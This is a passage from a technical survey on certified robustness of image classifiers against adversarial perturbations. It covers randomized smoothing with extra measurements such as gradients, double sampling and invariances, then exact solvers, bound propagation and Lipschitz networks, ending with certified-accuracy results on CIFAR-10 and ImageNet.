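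At a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, the same comparison lists 0% for ordinary smoothing and 21.0% for the split version. But Xia and colleagues used no σ above 0.50, and ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius of 2.0 at those noise levels. Cohen and colleagues had reached 19% with ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.00.

For two halves of equal size, Xia and colleagues' limit is √2 times the earlier one, so its dependence on d is unchanged, although they present the method as slowing the rate at which the radius shrinks with d. Splitting an image into k parts can raise the radius by a factor of at most √k for the same p, because an attacker can divide the change equally among the parts. To keep the ℓ∞ radius constant, the number of parts would have to grow in proportion to d. Going from CIFAR-10-sized images to ImageNet-sized ones would take at least 49 parts, each 32 by 32 pixels.

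## How much do further measurements of the black box help?

No one can prove a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p) from p alone, but a certifier who also measures something else about the same classifier, still using only its answers, can sometimes prove more. This is because each added measurement can rule out classifiers that fit the earlier ones. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) states this in general form. The certified region contains the shifts that are safe for every classifier matching all the measurements, so an additional exact measurement can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

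In the section on pointwise tightness, for example, classifier A returns "dog" above 0.8 and classifier B returns it only between −0.1 and 0.1. But under uniform noise between −1 and 1, both have p = 0.9 and a certified radius of 0.8 at x = 0.

Suppose the certifier also samples uniform noise between −2 and 2. A returns "cat" on 70% of these samples and B on 95%. B's "dog" inputs then have a total length of 0.2 in the wider interval, and the certifier knows from p that they already have a total length of 0.2 in the narrower one. So B returns "cat" everywhere between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1, apart from isolated points. B's certified radius rises to 1.8. A's radius remains 0.8 because A's smoothed answer changes at that distance. The smoothed classifiers are the same as before, and the certifier has assumed nothing about A or B.

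### Counting every class

The easiest extra measurement is to count the answers for every class in the samples the certifier already has, which needs no new queries. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "fox", a limit on the runner-up's probability raised the radius from 0.64 to 0.73. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this limit matters most at high noise levels, where the answers spread over many classes and the top class may have less than half of them.

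Dvijotham and colleagues' divergence framework goes further and can use the full distribution of f's outputs. Rose and Oprea note that it treats certification as a convex optimization problem, and Ettedgui and colleagues call the resulting certificates slightly better than existing ones.

Suppose f returns only labels, the noise is Gaussian, and distance is measured in ℓ2. Then the exact probabilities of the top two classes give as large a certified radius as the exact probabilities of all the classes. The layered classifier used to derive the two-number radius can match the measured probability of every class, and its smoothed answer still changes just beyond that radius.

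Scores can reveal more than labels. Suppose f's score for "cat" is exactly 0.9 on every noisy copy of x. With σ = 0.5, the average score alone certifies a radius of 0.64. But Gaussian noise can move x to any point, so the score must be 0.9 almost everywhere, and the true radius is unlimited.

### The gradient of the smoothed probability

Let p(x) again be the probability that f returns "cat" on noisy copies of x. Its gradient ∇p(x) lists how fast this probability changes as each entry of x changes. For Gaussian noise, the certifier can estimate it from labels:

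∇p(x) = E[ε · 1{f(x + ε) = cat}] / σ².

She averages the noise vectors that gave "cat", counting all the others as zero, and divides by σ².

As shown earlier, the gradient can't be longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and only a half-space classifier reaches that length. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the maximum is 0.35. A smaller measured length G rules out the half-space, so the worst case must be some other classifier. Levine and colleagues worked out which one and derived the resulting certificate, which Mohapatra and colleagues found independently.

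Let s be the position along the shift δ, as before. The task is to minimize the probability of "cat" at x + δ while keeping its probability at x equal to p and its slope along δ no steeper than −G. Both constraints are linear. A small patch of "cat" at position s adds its share of the noisy copies to p, and that share times s/σ² to the slope. With one Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, the worst-case classifier returns "cat" wherever

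Λ(s) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂s.

The likelihood ratio Λ is an exponential function of s, and the right-hand side is a straight line. An exponential curve crosses a line at most twice and lies below it only between the crossings. The "cat" region is therefore a slab between two parallel planes, with "dog" on both sides. If the planes are at s = −aσ and s = bσ, then a and b satisfy

Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σG.

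The radius is R = rσ, where r solves

Φ(b − r) + Φ(a + r) − 1 = 1/2.

This bound is tight because the slab is itself a classifier with the measured p and gradient length. Levine and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists for every possible pair of values. Certifying a larger radius would therefore require another measurement.

In the running example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius stays at 0.64 when the gradient has the maximum length. It rises to 0.71 at half that length and to 0.82 when the gradient is zero.

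### Why the gradient adds so little

A zero gradient helps most. The slab is then centered on x, and each side holds half of the "dog" probability.

| p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 1.1 |

When the attacker moves toward one "dog" region, he moves away from the other. The radius is therefore about what it would be if f made half as many errors, all on one side. That gives an upper limit of σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), which is 0.84σ for p = 0.6. Levine and colleagues describe the radius in that case as slightly below the limit, but solving their equation gives 0.68σ. The radius falls short of the limit because the "dog" region behind x is close enough to contain a noticeable share of the noisy copies even after the shift. At p = 0.99 this effect is negligible.

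The gain is small for large p because errors concentrated in two clumps on opposite sides of x can balance and give a zero gradient. The striped classifier from the section on the true radius has p = 0.9 and a gradient of almost exactly zero at every input. Using the gradient raises its certified radius from 0.64 to 0.82, while its true radius is unlimited. Levine and colleagues call their theorem a negative result for this reason. Since the bound is tight, no method that uses only the same two numbers can certify a larger radius.

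They also tested the certificate on the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes form intertwined spirals. The radii grew mostly for points near the middle of a spiral arm, where the other class lies on several sides and the gradient is small. Elsewhere the radii had little room to grow, because the standard certified regions of the two classes already nearly touched along much of the boundary.

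The gradient is worth more when even a small change in the output counts as a failure. At p = 0.6, "cat" has to lose only 0.1 of its probability before the answer changes, and over such a short drop the initial slope matters a great deal. Regression models with a narrow tolerance are similar. Zhang and Frank show that if the network's outputs on noisy copies have variance v, the smoothed output can change over a distance r by at most

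√(v − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + rG.

Suppose v = 1, σ = 0.5 and the output may change by at most 0.2. The certified radius is 0.10 if only the variance is known, and 0.26 if the gradient is also known to be zero.

In an experiment with rotated digits, adding the gradient raised the average certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210. Part of that gain came from a different noise level, since each method used its best σ (0.06 without the gradient and 0.75 with it). For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, both methods did best at σ = 0.75, and adding the gradient raised the average radius from 1.65 to 2.15. The confidence intervals in both experiments are exact only in the limit of many samples, so these certificates don't have the strict error guarantee standard for classifiers.

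### Estimating a gradient from labels

So far we have treated the gradient as known. For an image, estimating it takes far more samples than estimating p, because every entry of the average noise vector has its own sampling error. With p = 0.9 and 100,000 samples, the error in the average for a CIFAR-10 image is about as long as the longest true average possible for any classifier. For an ImageNet image, it is more than six times as long. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement of the whole vector would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

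The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which is much easier to estimate than the full gradient. The certifier divides the samples into two halves, averages the noise vectors in each, and takes the dot product of the two averages. The errors in the two averages are independent, so in high dimensions they are nearly at right angles and add little to the dot product. The number of samples needed therefore grows with √d instead of d, where d is the number of entries in the input.

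Measuring the gradient as well as p slightly lowers the certifier's bound on p, because she has to divide her total allowed error probability, say 0.1%, between the two. With few samples, the second-order certificate can therefore be smaller than the ordinary one. Levine and colleagues' estimator needs a number of samples proportional to d, and even after shrinking handwritten digits to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant gain below 10 million samples per image.

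Levine and colleagues then proposed dipole smoothing, a measurement for which the number of queries needed doesn't depend on d. For each noise vector ε, the certifier queries both x + ε and x − ε. If f returns "dog" at both, the two errors lie on opposite sides of x, and the attacker can't move toward both at once. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.82 if every error has a mirror image, the same as for a zero gradient. If no error has one, the radius stays at 0.64. If errors at opposite points are independent, f errs at both points in only 1% of pairs, and the radius is 0.65. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found modest gains, especially with a million samples, and mostly for images whose radii were already small.

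The gradient's direction matters for distances other than ℓ2. Suppose G has its maximum value, so that f must be a half-space classifier, and all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. The ℓ2 radius is still 0.64. But an attacker who changes a single entry moves almost parallel to the boundary, so the ℓ1 radius rises from 0.64 to about 35. This is an extreme case, but it explains the results of Mohapatra and colleagues, who reused Cohen and colleagues' networks with 200,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. The ℓ2 radii improved only marginally, while the ℓ1 radii and the radii for attacks on a single color channel improved substantially. Their ℓ1 results were still below those for uniform noise, which does poorly for ℓ2.

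For ℓ∞, the certificate requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Estimating that sum still takes a number of samples proportional to d, and even 4 million samples per CIFAR-10 image brought only a small improvement.

### Measuring every derivative

Beyond the gradient, a certifier could measure second and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise, p(x) equals its Taylor series everywhere, however irregular f is. All the derivatives at x therefore determine the probability of "cat" at every other point. The consistent set then contains only one smoothed classifier, and the certificate is exact (for two classes, or when the top class must keep a majority).

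The theorems on dimension from the previous section therefore don't extend to certificates that use derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues present their own first-order method only as a proof of concept, and the general theorem is far from a usable method because it involves so many derivatives. An input with 3,072 entries has 3,072 first derivatives, about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and about 4.8 billion distinct third derivatives.

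### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* replaces derivatives with a second top-class probability, measured under different noise. The smoothed classifier g is unchanged, and the second noise is used only to compute the certificate. If ε is the smoothing noise and η the second noise, the task is to

minimize P(h(x + δ + ε) = cat) over all classifiers h, subject to P(h(x + ε) = cat) = p and P(h(x + η) = cat) = q.

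The worst-case classifier returns "cat" wherever the density of the noisy copies of x + δ is below λ₁ times the first noise density around x plus λ₂ times the second. For the noise distributions in the paper, binary searches find λ₁ and λ₂ in about 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with around 200 seconds to collect the samples for an ImageNet image.

The second probability can greatly increase the certified radius. Suppose an input x has 3,072 entries, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, and f returns "cat" within a distance of 27.8 from x and "dog" everywhere else. The ball of "cat" inputs contains 60% of the noisy copies, so p = 0.6 and the ordinary radius is 0.13. For the second noise, the certifier uses the same Gaussian but discards every draw longer than 27.8, and she finds q = 1. This means f returns "cat" throughout the ball, apart from a set with probability zero. These inputs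 account for all of p, so f must return "dog" outside the ball. She has identified f, and the certified radius rises to the true radius of about 2.2.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this example. For two classes, if the second noise distribution covers exactly the region where f returns one of them, then p and q together give an exact certificate. Such a distribution exists for every base classifier, but the certifier would have to know f's decision region to find it. She would also need to know that q is exactly 1, which she cannot establish from a finite number of samples.

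Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an easily chosen second noise is enough for a large radius. It assumes that f returns "cat" on all noisy copies closer to x than some distance T, where a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter than T. The paper calls this the concentration property. If it holds and the number of entries d is large enough, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

0.02σ√d.

Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ at any image size. With σ = 0.5, that is about 2.5 brightness steps.

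The theorem's smoothing noise is a generalized Gaussian, which has the same average squared length as ordinary Gaussian noise but spreads the lengths much more widely. More than half of its draws have a squared length of at most 98% of the average. A shift of 0.02σ√d is nearly at right angles to almost every draw, so it barely changes their lengths. Most of these shorter draws therefore stay within T of x after the shift. Since f is known to return "cat" within that distance, "cat" keeps at least half of the answers.

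With ordinary Gaussian noise, the concentration property isn't enough to certify a radius proportional to √d. For the ball classifier above, the true radius grows only from about 2.2 to 5.9 when d rises from 3,072 to 150,528 and the ball again holds 60% of the noisy copies. A radius proportional to √d, as in the theorem, would multiply by 7 over the same range. Theorem 6 proves that no method can certify such a radius in such a case, because the smoothed answer changes at a shorter distance.

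The certificate needs only samples under the two kinds of noise, and it is sound for every base classifier. Only Theorem 2, which concerns how large the radius will be, assumes that f has the concentration property. If f lacks this property, q will usually be lower and the radius smaller, but the certificate will still be sound.

That theorem also covers fewer cases than its formula suggests. Its proof requires at least 25,000 entries, which ImageNet images have and CIFAR-10 images don't. The concentration property also allows no errors closer than T. The paper tested a network on 100 ImageNet images and concluded that the property may hold for a significant portion of them. But from 50,000 unanimous answers, one can conclude only that q is at least 0.99985, with an error probability of 0.05%. The worst-case classifier can put errors with the remaining 0.015% probability where the shift makes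 them much more likely. In the paper's simulations, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d, although the radius remained larger than the one from p alone.

### Measured gains from double sampling

The experiments in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* used 100,000 samples per image for each method. The ordinary certificate used all of them to estimate p, while double sampling used half for p and half for q. The table gives the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified, for networks trained on noisy images in the simplest way.

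| Images | Radius 0.5, p alone | Radius 0.5, p and q | Radius 2.0, p alone | Radius 2.0, p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 97.0% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 42.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 47.0% | 48.4% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The second measurement helped in nearly every comparison, and with all three training methods. But both columns use generalized Gaussian noise, which isn't the best choice for the ordinary certificate. According to the paper, ordinary Gaussian noise combined with strong training and the certificate from p alone gave similar or slightly better results. So double sampling showed that more information tightens the bound for a given smoothed classifier, but it didn't produce the most robust classifiers overall.

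Training may explain part of this. In one of the paper's experiments, a network was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, and double sampling roughly doubled its certified radius. Training on the generalized noise made the network more robust but also raised p, so the second measurement could add less. No one had yet designed a training method for the new certificate.

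Shu and colleagues improved the method by changing the smoothing noise again. The generalized Gaussian contains a factor that falls exponentially with the square of the noise length, and they replaced the square with other powers. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 6.4% over the original version. Smaller powers work better when the concentration property holds almost completely. It usually didn't for real classifiers, and larger powers work better in that case.

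The similarly named *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead chooses a noise level for each input and proves that the standard certificate remains valid if the level is constant throughout the certified region. This gives good accuracy at both small and large radii, but the gain comes from building a different smoothed classifier. The certificate for each input still uses the same information as the standard certificate.

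### Many noise distributions

A certifier can continue with a third noise distribution, a fourth and so on. Ettedgui and colleagues analyze this with the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé published in 1952. Let π₀ be the density of the noisy copies of x + δ, and let π₁, …, πₙ be the densities of the noises used for measurement. For positive numbers k₁, …, kₙ, define the region

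S = {z : π₀(z) ≤ k₁π₁(z) + … + kₙπₙ(z)}.

If a classifier's "cat" region contains at least as much of the noise from each measurement as S does, it also contains at least as much of the noise around x + δ. The earlier exchange argument proves this, with the weighted sum in place of a single density multiplied by t. If the certifier can choose the weights so that S matches every measured probability, the classifier that returns "cat" on S is the worst case, and the bound is tight for that set of measurements.

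Ettedgui and colleagues prove that with enough noise distributions, the bound comes as close as desired to the exact certificate. Their smoothing noise is uniform on a cube. They divide the space around x into a grid of small cubes and measure f under uniform noise on each one. A small cube counts as "cat" only if f returns "cat" throughout it, so the total can't overstate the probability of "cat" at a shifted input. The only error comes from cubes that the decision boundary crosses, and their total volume shrinks as the grid gets finer, provided the boundary isn't pathological.

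Unlike the result about derivatives, this one recovers the base classifier f and not only its Gaussian-smoothed version, so it applies to any smoothing noise. It is consistent with the earlier proof that queries alone certify nothing, because the certificate is still for g.

This construction is impractical for images because the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of entries. Halving the space just once along each entry of a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072 cubes, a number with 925 digits. Far fewer measurements can be enough if the certifier knows something about the boundary's shape. For a cone with its tip at x and an unknown angle, two noise distributions are enough.

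Even with a moderate number of distributions, one still has to find the worst-case region S. Ettedgui and colleagues describe fitting k₁, …, kₙ as a hard optimization problem in which each step may require estimating an integral over thousands of dimensions. The numbers can also be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about e^−1504.

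They found ways to reduce some of these difficulties. If all the noises are uniform, there are at most 2ⁿ regions to try, whatever the values of k₁, …, kₙ. If the measurement noises are Gaussian and centered on x, the integrals need only two random numbers per sample, one for the position along the line of the shift and one for the distance from that line. Fitting the multipliers remains difficult even then, and the researchers left a working implementation to future research.

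## How much does knowledge of the classifier's structure buy?

A known property of f raises the bound only if it rules out the worst-case classifier, and the same is true of an extra noise distribution or a gradient. With Gaussian noise, the worst case is a half-space. Knowing that f's scores are continuous doesn't rule it out. Knowing that f's decision regions are convex doesn't either, because both sides of a half-space are convex, so convexity leaves the radius at 0.64 in the running example, where σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

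A property that rules out only some half-spaces may also leave the radius unchanged. Suppose f ignores the bottom half of every image, so that no change to those pixels affects its output. Half-spaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to a change in the top half are still possible, so the ℓ2 radius remains 0.64, even though the certifier can now prove a much larger region safe.

### Smooth base classifiers

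Trained networks rarely switch from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another at a single surface, so some smoothness is a natural assumption. Suppose f's score for "cat" is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the certifier counts labels, this assumption doesn't improve the certificate, however small L is. The label flips where the score crosses one half, even if the score changes gradually there, so the half-space remains in the consistent set.

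The assumption helps if the smoothed classifier averages scores instead of counting labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* derives the worst case for the slope of the average. In that case, the score falls from 1 to 0 along a ramp of width 1/L instead of in one step. By symmetry, the average score is one half at the middle of the ramp, so the radius is the distance from x to that point. Averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging a step over Gaussian noise plus uniform noise of width 1/L. The ramp therefore acts like extra noise, and the amount it adds to the radius depends on the size of 1/L relative to σ. The following radii are for an average score of 0.9.

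| σ | L | Radius without the assumption | Radius with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.641 | 0.647 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.641 | 0.743 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 0.154 | 0.180 |

The first row is realistic for an ordinary network. The paper reports a search for the steepest change near test images in a ResNet-110, a standard image classifier. The search found a constant of about 19 when the network was trained on noise with σ = 0.5 and 235 when it was trained without noise, so training on noise does make networks smoother. But even a proven limit of 19 would not visibly increase the radius at σ = 0.5.

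The 19 is also not a proven limit, because a search can miss steeper places. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a proven limit with little computation, but for this network it is about 9.7 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the search found 4.8 and the product of the layers' limits was 6. Applying the paper's method to LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12 moved certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. The radii in that experiment used constants found by search, so they help explain the gap between the two accuracies but don't guarantee robustness.

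*SPLITZ* (2024) combines smoothing and Lipschitz limits differently, by splitting the network in two and adding the noise between the halves. If the first half is L-Lipschitz, a shift of length r at the input becomes a shift of at most Lr where the noise is added, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p)/L. With L = 0.5, the radius doubles for the same p. But the first half also brings images of different classes closer together, which makes the same noise more damaging and tends to lower p.

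Limiting a network's weights can also help train a better smoothed classifier, though it does not tighten the robustness bound for a given p. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) penalizes weights that stretch their inputs strongly, and its theorem limits the error rate on new data under attack.

### Inputs rounded to 0 or 1

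A much cruder fact about f, that it starts by rounding its input, can rule out the half-space. Lee and colleagues consider black-and-white images whose pixels are 0 or 1. Gaussian noise turns each pixel into an arbitrary number, and f rounds every number above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

A certifier who doesn't know about the rounding has to use the Gaussian certificate. Changing r pixels shifts the image by an ℓ2 distance of √r, so she can certify r changes if √r < σΦ⁻¹(p). If she does know, she can treat the noise and rounding as a single step that flips each pixel with probability Φ(−0.5/σ), and apply the certificate for flipped bits from the section on pointwise tightness.

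For σ = 0.594, the flip probability is 0.2. With p = 0.9, the Gaussian radius is 0.76, which doesn't cover one changed pixel. If the attacker changes a pixel from 0 to 1, the worst-case classifier for this radius returns "dog" whenever that pixel's noisy value is above 0.76. A classifier that rounds cannot do this, because it treats 0.6 and 0.9 alike. The worst it can do is return "dog" on half of the inputs where the pixel rounds to 1. "Cat" then still has probability 0.6 after the change, and the certified radius is one pixel.

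The benefit disappears when a rounding classifier can reproduce the half-space. At p = 0.8, the half-space's boundary is at exactly 0.5, so this is possible, and both certificates give a lower bound of 0.2 for one changed pixel.

On MNIST, Lee and colleagues computed both certificates for the same smoothed network. The average certified radius was 1.799 pixels without knowledge of the rounding and 3.456 with it. The share of images both correctly classified and certified against four changed pixels rose from 11.9% to 52.4%. However, a network trained on Gaussian noise without rounding had an average radius of 2.378. Choosing the network with rounding over this one therefore adds about 1.1 pixels to the average radius, which is less than the 1.7-pixel difference between the two certificates.

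The calculation needs exact arithmetic with very large whole numbers, because many of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. For MNIST it takes less than a second per radius. For ImageNet-sized images it takes about four days for each radius and noise level, but the result applies to every image and every model.

### A decision tree

Lee and colleagues found that the black-box bound for molecules fell short by about 0.4 on average. They could measure this gap because their base classifier was a decision tree that used each binary feature at most once.

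Suppose the noise flips each feature with probability 0.2. At every node, a noisy input follows the branch for the feature's true value with probability 0.8 and the other branch with probability 0.2. If the first branch leads to "cat" with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.70, the probability of "cat" at the node is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. An attacker who changes the feature swaps the two weights, which lowers the probability to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75.

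Because no feature appears twice, a change in one subtree has no effect on the other. An algorithm can therefore work upward from the leaves. For each node and each number of changes k, it finds the lowest probability of "cat" that k changes can produce from that node down. It does this by trying every way to divide the changes between the node and its two subtrees. The value at the root is the exact certificate. This dynamic programming method avoids trying every combination of changes, of which there are more than 10²³ for ten changes among 1,024 features.

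If the node in the example is the root, p is 0.9 and the black-box bound after one change is 0.6, while the actual value for this feature is 0.75. To reach 0.6, one branch would have to return "cat" every time and the other branch half the time.

The exact certificate uses the particular tree, which is much more information than knowing that f is a tree. Consider a tree that returns "dog" only when two particular features both differ from their values in x. It has p = 0.96. Changing one of those features in the input lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.84, and changing both lowers it to 0.36. These are exactly the black-box bounds for p = 0.96. Since the worst case is itself a decision tree, knowing only that f is a decision tree would not improve the bounds here.

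Most of the predictions' stability still came from smoothing. In the same experiment, changing one feature could push an ordinary decision tree without noise to the wrong extreme on every molecule.

### Invariances

Gray-box certificates still rely on sampling, but they also use one fact about the classifier's design. For the shape classifiers that Schuchardt and Günnemann study, that fact is invariance to rotation or to the order in which a shape's points are listed.

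If f has such an invariance, then g has it too, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. A certificate for x therefore covers a ball around x and an equally large ball around every rotated copy of x. These copies can be far from x. For example, if a shape is made of 1,000 points, each one unit from the axis of rotation, a quarter turn moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 45. Schuchardt and Günnemann call certificates of this type orbit-based, because the set of all such copies is called the orbit of x.

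They also derive tight gray-box certificates, which look for the worst case only among classifiers that have the invariance. For example, suppose we know that f(z) = f(−z) for every input z. At x = 0, the worst case can no longer be a half-space on one side, because every "dog" region must have a mirror image on the other side. It is instead the classifier from the derivation section with "dog" on both sides, and the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

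Now suppose that x is 5 units from the center of symmetry. If the worst-case classifier returns "dog" just beyond x, the mirror image of that region is about 10 units away, where almost no noisy copies of x land. The radius around x therefore stays at 0.64, and the only gain is the second ball around −x. Inputs that are nearly symmetric themselves can benefit a great deal from the tight certificate, while others gain little beyond the extra balls. In their experiments, Schuchardt and Günnemann found that tight certificates can be much stronger than orbit-based ones, but that the orbit-based method is a good approximation in practice.

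### Messages in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform, by passing messages along the links between them. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* considers an attacker who controls whole nodes and can replace their features with anything. Because the size of the change is unlimited, a certified radius on feature values is useless. A black-box certificate also has to allow for a classifier that uses the features of the attacker's node directly, however far that node is from the one being classified.

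Message passing rules out that classifier. The attacker can influence the answer only through messages that arrive, and the method intercepts messages at random. Suppose each message gets through with probability 0.5 and the attacker is two links away, with a single path to the target. His influence reaches the target in a quarter of the random draws. In the other draws the answer is the same as before the attack, so the probability of "cat" is still at least 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If the attacker were one link away, the bound would be 0.40, which is too low to certify the answer.

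These guarantees get stronger with distance and weaker with more paths. With two separate two-link paths, the influence arrives with probability 0.44 and the bound falls to 0.46. Removing one of those paths restores the certificate, and the paper reports that thinning out a graph significantly improves certified robustness.

### Exact solvers and bound propagation

With white-box access, the consistent set contains only f, so any gap between the certified and the true radius comes from approximations in the computation rather than missing information. White-box methods also usually certify f itself, so the operator doesn't have to replace it with a smoothed version.

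A very small network is enough to compare the main methods. It takes one number x, and its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is

m(x) = 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, 2x).

The two maxima are ReLU units, the most common building block of neural networks. A ReLU unit keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. So m is 1 for negative x and 1 − x for positive x, which means the answer changes at x = 1 and the true radius at x = 0 is 1.

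| Method | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1.00 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.00 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.50 |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 0.32 |

An exact solver uses the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding the lowest score difference within a given distance is a standard problem. The solver has to account for every possible pattern of on and off units. Here there are two, since both units are on for positive x and off for negative x, but k units can have up to 2^k patterns. Solvers can often discard many patterns without examining them, though not in the worst case, as the earlier NP-completeness result implies. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a solver that answers yes or no for a given distance can also find the radius, by repeatedly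 halving the interval that contains it.

For x between −r and r, interval bound propagation bounds the first unit between 0 and r and the second between 0 and 2r. The lowest difference consistent with these ranges is 1 − 2r, so the method certifies a radius of 0.5. It is loose because it allows the first unit to be 0 while the second is 2r, although no single x produces both values.

A linear relaxation keeps some of that connection. It replaces each ReLU unit with the values that lie above two straight lines and below a third, all of which depend on x. In this example the relaxation loses nothing. Errors usually accumulate over many layers, but Cullen and colleagues note that such relaxations typically give tighter bounds than intervals do.

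Both methods need special training, because the bounds for an ordinary network quickly become too wide to certify anything. The training adds a term that rewards narrow output ranges, which takes extra time and memory and restricts the choice of architecture. Cullen and colleagues consider both methods infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. They add that until very recently the methods could handle hardly any nonlinear units other than ReLU.

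### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

The last row of the table multiplies together a limit on how much each layer can stretch distances. The first layer turns x into x and 2x, which stretches distances by √5, and subtracting one unit from the other can stretch them by √2. The product is 3.16, and since m(0) = 1, the certified radius is 1/3.16 = 0.32. The network's actual Lipschitz constant is 1, but the calculation assumes that the same change in input is stretched as much as possible by every layer.

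Lipschitz networks avoid most of this loss by design. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. For a network with several classes whose scores have the constant L, the ℓ2 radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

The √2 appears because the two scores can move toward each other at the same time. If L is known in advance, one run of the network gives both the answer and the radius, without sampling or the chance of error it brings.

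Brau and colleagues illustrate why a large difference between scores is not enough to establish robustness. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a difference of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but that difference fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

Designers use orthogonal weight matrices to keep a layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 without discarding information. These matrices rotate or reflect their input, so they preserve all distances. An early approach added a penalty for matrices that were not orthogonal, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods use a fixed formula to compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers, which slows down training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves from one orthogonal matrix to the next during training. It also combines neighboring pixels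 by shifting the image rather than by using the usual filters. These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

The restrictions still reduce accuracy, and they exclude some successful designs. The attention layers in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, multiply parts of the input by one another, so their output can change arbitrarily fast. Some modified versions limit this rate of change, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Training for larger radii also lowers ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues' best ImageNet network labeled 57.0% of images correctly when trained for a radius of 0.14, and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

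A Lipschitz certificate is loose wherever the scores change more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows. If the difference between two classes' scores shrinks at half the permitted rate on the way to the boundary, the true radius is twice the certified one. Some researchers therefore train networks whose score is close to the distance from the boundary, because the certificate would be exact if the two were equal.

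The certified radius can also be too large if L is underestimated. A common algorithm for finding how much a matrix can stretch its input approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius. Brau and colleagues point to newer algorithms that approach the answer from above.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. Hu and colleagues' January 2026 results were the best for Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure they reported.

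*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results for smoothing. It uses denoised smoothing, with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise. Because the cleaned image can differ noticeably from the original, the method looks for noise that leads to especially misleading cleaned images and trains the classifier on those images.

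The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. The two groups mostly report it at different radii, but it can't rise as the radius grows, so a result at one radius limits the possible values at nearby radii.

| Images and ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 68.6% to 81.7% | 69.6% |
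| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | at most 55.8% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 41.2% | at least 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 22.4% | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, it is unclear which approach is ahead at small radii, but smoothing is ahead at a radius of 0.50. The comparison is uneven because Hu and colleagues used a network with 512 million parameters and extra generated training images, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier. Extra data matters a lot here. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points to the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks.

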